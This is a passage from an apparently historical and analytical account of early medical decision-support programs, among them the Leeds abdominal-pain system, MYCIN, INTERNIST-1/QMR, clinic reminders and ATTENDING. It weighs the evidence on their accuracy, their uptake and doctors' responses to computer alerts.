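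The study's basic weakness is that it compares two periods. Anything else that changed when the computer arrived, such as the staff, the mix of patients or the attention senior surgeons paid to abdominal pain, could have affected the results. Adams and colleagues checked the patients' ages, sexes and diagnoses and found them similar in both periods. They also knew that people may work better when someone is studying them. They argued that the design in the four hospitals with separate groups corrected for this, but the other four hospitals lacked this safeguard.

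Liu and colleagues were more critical, objecting that the researchers should not have pooled the results because each hospital had followed its own protocol, which in effect made the project eight separate studies. They also considered an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison probably the weakest design for an evaluation. The trends were similar in all the hospitals with data from both periods, which makes a local coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule out that doctors in every hospital were more careful because they were being watched.

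Adams and colleagues gave the computer only part of the credit, calling it "merely a part" of a package that encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. They had also worried that doctors might defer to the computer and stop making their own decisions. They concluded that this had not happened, based mostly on their impression of how doctors behaved. They did not report how often a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because the computer favoured a wrong one, which is the figure that would reveal automation bias.

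### Clinicians who beat the program

Graham Sutton published two critiques of the system in 1989. The first, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), reviewed the earlier research and found poor trial design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics. Sutton thought the program lacked common sense and was less accurate than clinicians. He accepted that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the program, but attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback.

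Later that year, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reported a test on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

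The program's accuracy had fallen from 92% in its home hospital to 68% in eight English hospitals and barely half in parts of Scotland. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed 32 studies of programs and scoring systems for abdominal pain. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease to the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the site that had developed the tool as in tests elsewhere. It was three times as high when the developers ran the test themselves as when others did.

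Bias could account for some of this, but there are also good reasons why a sound program might travel badly. Hasman noted that hospitals receive different mixes of patients, depending on which cases family doctors refer to them. In the example above, the two findings gave an 86% probability of appendicitis when 36% of patients had it. In a later British trial with emergency patients, only 6% had appendicitis. With that starting point and the same findings, the probability is

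$$\frac{0.06 \times 0.70 \times 0.80}{0.06 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.94 \times 0.20 \times 0.25} \approx 0.42$$

A program that still used the Leeds proportions would print 86% for a patient who probably has nothing seriously wrong. Doctors elsewhere also interpreted the terms on the form differently, which changes the other numbers. Hasman warned that this could make the system dangerous, and that hospitals had to train their doctors before they could use it well.

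Sutton's test is good evidence that hospitals could not install the program anywhere and expect expert diagnoses, but it does not show that the program had no useful role. The test compared the program with clinicians, and a program that is right less often than a clinician can still help if the two make different mistakes. The review by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to think that they do. In 13 studies that compared tools directly with unaided doctors, the tools' false-alarm rate was 38% lower. The tools may also have missed about a third more patients who had the disease, although that difference could be due to chance. A surgeon inclined to operate might therefore learn something from a program whose diagnosis does not support surgery.

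The value of the advice also depends on who receives it. In the CLRC's figures from Edinburgh, junior doctors were right in 61% of cases, registrars in 65% and consultants, the most senior doctors, in 76%. The simple Bayesian program was right in 74%, so its advice would have been useful to junior doctors and registrars but not obviously to consultants. Adams and colleagues recommended their system for inexperienced doctors and did not consider it a substitute for a consultant's opinion.

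### Was it the form, the feedback or the advice?

The developers later compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991). The study covered 12,506 patients in a London emergency department and on surgical wards in Yorkshire. Doctors used forms alone, forms with computer advice on the patient in front of them, or forms with a computer-based teaching package. All three improved the doctors' diagnoses and decisions. Adding computer advice worked better than forms alone, but adding the teaching package worked at least as well as adding the advice.

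This suggests that doctors gained much of the computer's benefit by learning which findings usually go with which diseases, without needing a second opinion on each patient. That is a little hard to reconcile with the 1974 report, in which the improvement faded. Perhaps the lessons need repeating, especially in hospitals where junior doctors soon move on. Like the earlier comparisons, this one was also weakened because the researchers studied groups of doctors in different periods.

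The best evidence comes from a trial that Wellwood and colleagues published in 1992. They assigned 40 doctors at random to four groups, who saw 5,193 patients between them. Liu and colleagues looked for randomised trials of any decision aid for abdominal pain and found that this was the only one that met their standards. They recalculated its results:

| Help for the doctor | Appendicitis cases that the first doctor diagnosed | Patients admitted to hospital | Patients who had an unnecessary laparotomy |
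|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.9% |
| Form | 42.4% | 38.2% | 1.5% |
| Form and computer | 47.9% | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Form, computer and monthly feedback meetings | 45.6% | 34.2% | 1.2% |

The form again made the largest difference to diagnosis. Adding the computer raised the share of appendicitis cases that doctors recognised from 42% (39 of 92) to 48% (35 of 73), but with so few patients this change could easily be chance. Even the overall difference between the groups is uncertain. Liu and colleagues call it statistically significant in one place, but in another, after allowing for differences between individual doctors, they give a 7% probability that it arose by chance.

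The result for admissions is firmer. Doctors with forms admitted fewer patients, the computer made no further difference, and the feedback meetings seem to have reduced admissions again. The differences in unnecessary operations and perforated appendices were too small to rule out chance. Appendices perforated in 1.3% of the patients of unaided doctors and in 0.6 to 0.8% of patients in the other groups. The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the large fall in perforations that Adams and colleagues had reported.

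The studies suggest that most of the benefit came from collecting the right information in an orderly way. The form accounts for 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained in 1986, and for 14 of the 19.5 points separating doctors who had a form and a computer from unaided doctors in the randomised trial. The computer's advice probably improved diagnosis somewhat, accounting for up to about two-fifths of the total gain, but there is no sign that it reduced admissions. The effect of feedback is harder to judge because the randomised trial did not test it on its own, though it seems to have affected how doctors managed patients more than whether they recognised appendicitis.

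This result may underestimate how much the advice can help. Doctors in the computer group of the randomised trial used the computer for only half of their eligible patients, and they had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases. The trial measured the effect of making a computer available, which is what a hospital manager needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of whether the advice helps doctors who read it in time to use it.

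The form was also a product of the computer project. The Leeds team checked and defined each item because a program cannot use a finding that two doctors describe differently. Once the form existed, however, a hospital could photocopy it and use it without the computer.

### Why hospitals stopped using it

After the 1986 study, Adams and colleagues asked 100 doctors who had used the system for their opinions, and most of the 76 who replied liked it. About 94% wanted hospitals to make it more widely available, and only four disapproved of it on principle. But 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. The system also depended on extra staff, since research assistants operated the computer in about 30% of the cases where doctors were supposed to get its advice.

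Doctors' enthusiasm for the system did not last. Liu and colleagues cite one hospital where doctors at first used the computer for 64% of patients and later for only 10%. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system on trial in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely after a year. Interviews with the people involved pointed to a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help. The Leeds system was still used more than MYCIN, a 1970s American program that advised on treating infections and never entered regular use on the wards.

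The desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considered far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Results from another Bayesian program for abdominal pain suggest that speed affects how often doctors use such programs. In 1982, the program ran on a distant mainframe and took six minutes, and emergency doctors used it for 15% of patients. In 1991, a personal computer version took two minutes, and a different group of doctors used it for 44%.

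Doctors also ask for advice only when they feel they need it. In the randomised trial, they did not use the computer when they were overworked or thought the case was easy. Hasman describes a Dutch study of a program for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Doctors that confident have little reason to spend five minutes checking, and having the final say meant they could choose not to consult the computer at all.

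Hospitals scarcely used the Leeds system by 2006, according to *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006). In their longer review for the NHS, Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer. The figure depends heavily on their assumptions, but most of the measured benefit came from the form, so the computer would have had to be very cheap to compete. Surgeons had also gained CT scans. In research cited in the same review, these diagnosed suspected appendicitis with 93 to 98% accuracy, about as well as the Leeds computer had done in its own hospital in 1971.

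## Why was MYCIN never used on the wards, though it matched specialists?

The Leeds program did a single calculation from a form a doctor had already filled in. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, worked more like a specialist called in for advice. It asked about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which organisms might be causing it, and recommended antibiotics. It was an early expert system, a program that reasons from knowledge collected from specialists.

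Doctors often have to treat such infections before they know the cause, because the evidence is usually incomplete for the first day or two. They therefore choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous organisms. They can't prescribe everything, because extra drugs have toxic effects and can lead to further infections. The Stanford group had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly.

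### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN contained about 450 if-then rules, plus about 1,000 facts in tables. One of the rules, in paraphrase, was:

> If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The program used backward chaining, which means that it started from what it had to establish and worked back to the facts it needed:

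1. Take a goal, such as the identity of an organism.
2. Find the rules that could establish it.
3. Check each rule's conditions. A condition that is still unknown becomes a new goal, with its own rules.
4. If no rule can settle a condition, ask the doctor.
5. Combine the conclusions of all the rules that apply.

If the doctor answered that the organism was rod-shaped, the streptococcus rule failed and the program did not need to ask about chains. Once MYCIN had a list of likely organisms, a separate procedure chose drugs to cover them, allowing for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug.

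Backward chaining also spared the group from writing a program that could understand a doctor's description of a patient. Because MYCIN asked all the questions, doctors could usually answer in one or two words. But a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for MYCIN to ask about it.

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor. Specialists estimated how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held, on a scale up to 1. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, the combined factor is

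$$C = x + y\,(1 - x)$$

Suppose one rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.4 and another with 0.6. The first leaves the support 0.6 short of certainty. The second closes 60% of that gap, which adds 0.36, so the total is 0.76. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less, partly to avoid asking questions about remote possibilities. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, too little to put an organism on the list, while ten rules with factors of 0.4 would combine to 0.99. The method therefore worked only if fairly few rules applied to each conclusion.

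Certainty factors look like probabilities, and the group at first tried to justify them with probability theory. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's book, concedes that this attempt was flawed. The factors combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The group would have preferred separate numbers for the two, but could not get enough of them from the specialists.

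The exact values of the certainty factors mattered little. Specialists needed only four or five degrees of strength, and *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, reports that MYCIN's decisions barely changed when two members of the group varied how finely the factors were graded. This doesn't mean that certainty factors were better than Bayes' theorem. MYCIN's designers had argued that a Bayesian approach would become unworkable in a realistic system, but Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, answered that the Leeds program had worked with a very simple Bayesian approach.

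### WHY and HOW

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it. If the question was whether the organism grew in chains, the program displayed the streptococcus rule. A second WHY displayed the rule or goal that had led it to consider streptococcus. The doctor could also type HOW to find out where a fact had come from, such as the fact that the organism was round. The program then displayed the rules it had used or reported that the doctor had entered the fact earlier.

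The designers assumed that doctors would not consult a program whose reasoning they could not examine. Doctors ask colleagues for reasons as well as answers, partly to learn for the next case. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why it is appropriate may also be legally negligent. The WHY and HOW commands were supposed to let the doctor judge the program's reasoning before deciding. John Little had much the same purpose in wanting models that managers could understand.

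The commands only partly achieved this. They could show which rule the program had applied, but not why the rule was true. Many rules linked an observation to a conclusion without including the biology that connected them. The group discovered how much was missing when it tried to teach with the same rules and students found them hard to understand or remember. Wyatt judged the explanations inadequate for most purposes except helping programmers find errors. A doctor who already knew the medicine could probably check a rule from experience, but a doctor who didn't, and so needed the advice more, had less basis for judging it.

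### Ten patients and ten prescribers

The group evaluated MYCIN's advice three times. In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed its recommendations for 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75%. The second study used ten specialists, five of them from other centres, and had about the same result. The group was disappointed, because it had wanted 90% approval before letting doctors use the program. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". No one had measured how often specialists would approve of one another's advice, either.

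Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by mixing MYCIN's treatments with those chosen by people. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The treatments for each case came from ten prescribers: MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training), a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the treatments without knowing who had proposed them or that one prescriber was a program.

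| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
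| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

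The top score was only 65%, but the evaluators disagreed so much that nobody could have scored close to 100%. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen penicillin themselves, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. On average, two evaluators disagreed four times out of ten about whether a treatment was acceptable.

The group later scored each evaluator by the same standard, using colleagues' ratings of treatments that matched the evaluator's own. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half scored higher than MYCIN. These scores are probably a little high, because the analysis had to leave out nine of the evaluators' 80 treatments because no prescriber had proposed the same ones. The results still suggest that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists but not as good as the best in the country.

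With only ten cases, the study could not show that MYCIN was better than the best Stanford specialist. MYCIN led by two ratings out of 80, and the group found that 37 of the evaluators' 800 ratings were inconsistent with their other answers. A statistical test confirmed that the ten prescribers were not equally good, which was to be expected because one was a medical student. The test compared scores from different evaluators, so it also could not show how the ranking would change with ten different patients.

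The result is more convincing as evidence that MYCIN was competent, since it did far better than the student on cases that were both varied and difficult. Yu and colleagues added that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed its competence. But in the blinded study MYCIN worked from written summaries, so someone else had already examined the patients and decided which facts to record. As in the first Leeds trial, no doctor saw the program's advice before deciding, so the study could not show whether the advice would improve anyone's decisions.

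### Why the group never tried it on patients

By their own account, MYCIN's developers intended from the start to test the program on the wards but never did, so ward doctors had no chance to refuse it. Their account doesn't support the explanations sometimes given, that doctors refused to use a good program or that fear of lawsuits kept it out of hospitals.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the fullest account of the decision, explains that a trial would have taken relatively little extra work. The MYCIN group held back because it expected doctors to find the program unacceptable "for mundane reasons". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. When other people were using the same computer, the pauses between questions could stretch a consultation to half an hour or an hour. Many of the answers were laboratory results already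 stored on other computers at Stanford.

The group considered connecting the machines, but it lacked the resources, and its research computer could not have offered doctors reliable service anyway. Moving MYCIN to its own computer was also unrealistic because the program was large and depended on Interlisp, a programming language that ran on few machines, and nobody in the group wanted to rewrite it.

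No one tested this prediction by timing MYCIN on a busy ward, but it was probably right, since even the five minutes that the Leeds program needed had been too long for many doctors.

MYCIN also went unused for reasons unrelated to how doctors would react. Two of the group's medical experts were leaving Stanford. After the first three years, the group could get money for research on artificial intelligence but not for extending MYCIN's medical knowledge. It had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in new programs. MYCIN covered too few kinds of infection to justify the cost of a computer. The group stopped developing it in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

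It is impossible to tell how much each reason mattered. In their own account, MYCIN's builders may overstate the practical obstacles and understate their loss of interest, although they do admit to it. Money might have solved several of the practical problems, such as connecting MYCIN to the laboratory computers.

Liability played a smaller part than is often claimed. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, and the group thought doctors' legal duties made explanations necessary. But neither chapter gives fear of lawsuits as a reason for abandoning the ward trial.

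### What doctors wanted from such a program

In 1980 the group surveyed 146 doctors. Teach and Shortliffe, who had written his doctoral dissertation on MYCIN, reported the results in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). Eighty-five of the doctors had signed up for a course on computers in medicine, and the other 61 had not but worked at Stanford or nearby. All the doctors rated how important various abilities would be in a program that gave medical advice, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

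| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Respond to voice commands, without typing | 0.26 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

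The doctors did not demand perfection, but they wanted to know the reasons for the advice and did not want the program to set the standard for their work. MYCIN could explain its advice to some extent, but access was very poor because doctors could reach it only through a terminal connected to a shared research computer.

The doctors were not especially hostile. On average they accepted five or six of eight proposed medical uses of computers, although surgeons accepted fewer than other doctors. They thought it slightly unlikely that advisory programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems, and slightly likely that patients would blame the programs for mistakes. They thought it quite unlikely that such programs would waste their time, though using MYCIN might have changed their minds.

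The survey has limits as an explanation of what happened to MYCIN. It took place about two years after development stopped, and most respondents were interested enough in the subject to take a course on it. Of the 149 doctors the researchers approached outside the course, only 41% replied. Respondents were also giving opinions about programs in general, and what people say they want from an imaginary program may not predict whether they will use a real one. The group had admitted that only a controlled trial in a clinic could prove that explanations made a difference.

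ONCOCIN, the group's next medical program, provided stronger evidence. It helped doctors follow experimental treatment plans for cancer. This time the group began by studying how information moved through the clinic. Doctors already filled in a paper chart at each visit, so ONCOCIN put the same chart on a screen and let them enter facts in any order. This took five to seven minutes and replaced work they would have done anyway. ONCOCIN then displayed a recommended treatment, which the doctor could accept or change.

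ONCOCIN entered limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. This suggests that doctors would use an expert system if it fitted their routine, but the comparison with MYCIN is imperfect because cancer doctors had helped to build ONCOCIN and their patients' treatment already followed detailed written plans.

### A program that took over the diagnosis

Another group, at the University of Pittsburgh, was working on a much more ambitious program called INTERNIST-1. It covered all of internal medicine, which includes most non-surgical diseases of adults. Its medical knowledge came largely from Jack Myers, a former head of the university's department of medicine, whom other leading doctors consulted about their hardest cases. He worked with computer scientist Harry Pople and medical student Randolph Miller. By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, the program contained profiles of more than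 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program scored each disease. A disease gained points for every finding it could explain, and more if the finding strongly suggested that disease. It lost points for findings that patients with the disease usually have but the patient lacked, and for important findings it could not explain.

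Suppose a patient has jaundice, has recently been drinking alcohol and is tender in the upper right of the abdomen. The program gives alcoholic hepatitis 4 points for the jaundice, 10 for the drinking and 10 for the tenderness. It subtracts 15 because most people with the disease have a fever and this patient doesn't, which leaves a score of 9. If a liver biopsy then shows Mallory bodies, a kind of damage typical of the disease, the program adds 20.

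The program then identified the leading disease's competitors, which were diseases that explained much the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program adopted it as a diagnosis. Otherwise, it requested more findings. After each diagnosis, it set aside the findings that disease could explain and repeated the process with the rest. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

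Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, which involved 43 major diagnoses. They compared its diagnoses with those of the hospital doctors who had treated the patients and those of the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
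| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases diagnosed that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program performed nearly as well as the hospital doctors, which is impressive for such a simple scoring method. However, the researchers had left out 23 of their original 42 cases because each involved at least one major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge. This was reasonable for testing the method, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient can't check in advance whether the program covers the disease.

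The most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program diagnosed a brain disorder that results from liver failure, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared, or reason about where in the body a problem was. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

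### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1 would have been hard to use even if it had been more accurate. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) recalls that analysing one case typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, enter the findings, and watch while the program slowly worked through them.

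Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that early designers' ambitions had contributed to doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic programs. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts and waits for an answer. Miller came to think that this misjudged what doctors needed, because few lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Most need help with part of it, such as thinking of a rare disease or choosing the next test. The doctor has also talked to the patient and knows how the illness developed, which INTERNIST-1 could not record. Miller therefore regarded the doctor as the most important part of the arrangement.

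In the mid-1980s Miller and Myers rebuilt the program for personal computers as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. They kept the medical knowledge they had collected but changed how doctors could use it. A doctor could ask QMR, for example:

- which findings are most common in a particular disease, as in a textbook;
- which diseases could explain a few puzzling findings. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart lining first;
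- how well the doctor's own diagnosis fitted the patient, and what to check next;
- which findings would reveal complications of a disease the patient already had, such as diabetes.

The answers took between a few seconds and a few minutes. A full consultation in the old style was still available, but it was now only one option.

With INTERNIST-1, a doctor would have had the final say but little control over how the program reached its conclusion. With QMR, the doctor also chose the question and judged which facts were worth entering. MYCIN was in between, since a doctor could inspect its reasoning but not redirect it. Wyatt complained that programs of MYCIN's type "patronised their users" and welcomed Miller and Masarie's argument.

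The argument is persuasive about INTERNIST-1, but that program was also slow, hard to access and not accurate enough, so its failure doesn't show that the oracle model was the main problem. An oracle that answered quickly and was nearly always right might have been popular. Steering also carries a risk, because a doctor who has not thought of a disease may ask questions that never bring it up. QMR reduced this risk by ranking diseases the doctor had not suggested, but the doctor still had to choose which findings to enter.

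Wyatt offered a different explanation, that doctors seldom want help with diagnosis. In one study he cited, only 6% of doctors' searches of a medical database were about diagnosis, while 41% were about choosing a treatment. In a review of randomised trials, programs that advised on treatment or prevention improved practice in 33 of 45 trials, while diagnostic programs did so in only one of five, though five trials are too few to settle the matter. This explanation fits INTERNIST-1 better than MYCIN, because MYCIN's main purpose was to recommend treatment.

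QMR went on sale in 1990 and reached far more doctors than its predecessor, which only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could use. But doctors who tried QMR often expected it to do things it couldn't and overlooked things it could do. An hour's lecture was not enough to teach them, and they became regular users only if they worked on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers did not get this training. No single diagnostic program was in widespread use in 1994, according to *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Miller, 1994), and by 2010 QMR was no longer on sale.

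## When should the computer speak, and when should it keep quiet?

A doctor using QMR decided when to ask it something, so it was little help with a problem the doctor had overlooked. Other designers wanted programs to offer help unasked, so they had to work out when it would be welcome. Some programs reminded doctors of things they might have forgotten, while others waited for the doctor's plan and commented on it. In the 1990s a researcher at Microsoft proposed calculating whether an interruption was likely to be worth it.

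### Reminders in a clinic

In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (1976), Clement McDonald of Indiana University tested computer reminders on doctors in an outpatient clinic. He added 390 rules from the medical literature to a computerised record system. Most of the rules concerned conditions that doctors treat with drugs, such as high blood pressure, or that drugs cause, such as liver damage.

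*Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* (McDonald, 1976) describes a separate trial in a diabetes clinic that used simple rules of this kind. If a patient's drug required regular tests and the last result was too old, the computer suggested a new test. If an abnormal result mattered for treatment, it suggested a specific change.

Tang (1999) describes the outpatient trial in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*. The computer printed its reminders on a separate report and on the form the doctor used for the visit. A reminder could suggest asking about a symptom, ordering a test, or starting or changing a treatment. One group of residents received reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped. McDonald checked the forms by hand to see whether the doctors had done what the rules called for.

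Doctors responded to 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them. This is a large effect for a few printed lines, and it was similar for all three kinds of suggestion. But the trial took place in one clinic and measured what doctors did, not whether their patients were healthier. It also treated the rules as the standard of good care, so a doctor who had a good reason to skip a test counted as having missed it. That may explain some of the 49% of events that got no response even with a reminder.

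### Overload or ignorance?

McDonald thought many of the errors came from "man's limitations as a data processor". On this view, the doctors knew what to do but were busy and overlooked parts of thick records. The doubled response rate does not prove this by itself, because a reminder naming the right test would also help a doctor who had never heard of it.

Two other results support McDonald's explanation better. Doctors in their third year of postgraduate training did not do significantly better than those in their first. If the problem was ignorance, the extra training should have helped. Whether doctors had the reminders in the first or second half of the trial also made no significant difference. If doctors had been learning something new from the reminders, those who got them first should have done better afterwards without them.

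McDonald, Wilson and McCabe later tested the idea more directly in *Physician response to computer reminders* (1980). They added references to the relevant medical literature to some reminders and kept copies of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and they did not lead doctors to read any of the articles. This suggests that the doctors did not need persuading. It is weaker evidence that they already knew the medicine, since a busy doctor who did not know it might also follow a reminder without looking anything up.

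Tang thought doctors accepted the reminders easily because the rules matched what they already meant to do. MYCIN's designers had put much effort into explaining its advice, but a doctor hardly needs an explanation for a reminder that a blood test is overdue.

If doctors miss things because they are overloaded, they will not learn to do without reminders, and the computer has to keep sending them indefinitely. Reminders can also add to the overload, because a doctor who cannot keep up with everything in a patient's record cannot keep up with an unlimited number of reminders about it.

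### Why do doctors override so many alerts?

Electronic records have since made reminders much more common, usually as alerts on the screen. Some interrupt the doctor's work until the doctor responds, while others are icons the doctor can open or ignore. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a recent systematic review, found that only the interrupting kind had support from randomised trials. It also cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports override rates as high as 90% or more, but also reports that decision support has reduced medication errors in hospitals by up to 81%.

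A high override rate can result from looking for something rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and an alert catches 9 of them but also appears for 10% of the 990 safe ones. Doctors then see 108 alerts, of which 99 are false. A doctor who overrode only the false alerts would still override about 92% of the total.

Clinicians risk overriding alerts out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* warns that after enough false alarms, they may dismiss the real ones as well. This is plausible, but an override rate cannot show how often it happens. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that someone may override an alert because it is a duplicate, it comes at the wrong moment, or the decision is justified. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* objects that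 researchers usually infer fatigue from overrides and response times, assuming that tired clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them.

Alerts in one study warned doctors when a patient's genes might affect how the body handles anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. This may reflect alert fatigue, but the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, so doctors might have been dismissing warnings about drugs that their patients had already taken without trouble. Doctors were more likely to accept an alert when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription. The researchers suggested letting doctors "snooze" an alert for a year.

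Other alerts appear at the wrong point in the work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told hospital doctors to check which drugs a new patient had been taking at home. It appeared if a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, intended for staff admitting a patient to hospital, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Both rules may have been medically sound, but the people who saw the alerts could do nothing useful about them.

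Hospitals could make alerts harder to override, but that takes away some of the doctor's final say. According to the systematic review, one alert that came close to blocking the order altogether caused clinically important delays in treatment. Removing useless alerts is safer, though someone has to identify them first.

### A program that waits for a plan

An anaesthetist makes a plan for each patient before an operation. At Yale in the early 1980s, Perry Miller (not the Randolph Miller who built INTERNIST-1) wrote ATTENDING, a program that prompted the anaesthetist for this plan and then discussed it. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) explains that the program concentrated on risks and the trade-offs between them.

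In an invented case, a patient who has just eaten needs emergency surgery after losing a lot of blood. The anaesthetist plans to put the patient to sleep quickly and insert a breathing tube straight away, so that food from the stomach cannot enter the lungs. But a full dose of some anaesthetics, given quickly, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in someone who has lost blood. A useful critique would accept the reason for speed, point out the risk to blood pressure, and suggest a drug that lowers it less. Every plan may carry some risk, so the anaesthetist still has to choose which risk to accept.

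In *ATTENDING* (Miller, 1983), Perry Miller contrasted critiquing a doctor's plan with medical programs that in effect tried to tell doctors what to do. Randolph Miller and Masarie later made a similar objection to the "Greek Oracle". Perry Miller expected doctors to accept critiquing more readily and expected it to avoid some legal problems, presumably because the plan was still the doctor's own. The evidence for this was thin. In 1983 ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching residents, who are used to having someone question their plans.

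Programs of this kind became known as critiquing systems. Irandoust (2006) reviewed them for the Canadian defence department in *Critiquing systems for decision support* and noted that they need two inputs, the problem and the user's solution, while an expert system needs only the problem. A critiquing system can compare the user's solution with one of its own, or it can check the user's solution for particular faults. The second method works even if the program can't solve the problem itself. For example, a program with a list of ten common mistakes in building design can check an architect's drawing for them without being able to design a building.

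With a critiquing system, people start from a plan they understand and only have to consider what might be wrong with it. Irandoust observed that users of an expert system, by contrast, must accept or reject a solution that they had no part in working out and may not fully understand. Criticism from a computer may also be easier to take than criticism from a colleague, because nobody else hears it.

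### Identifying an antibody

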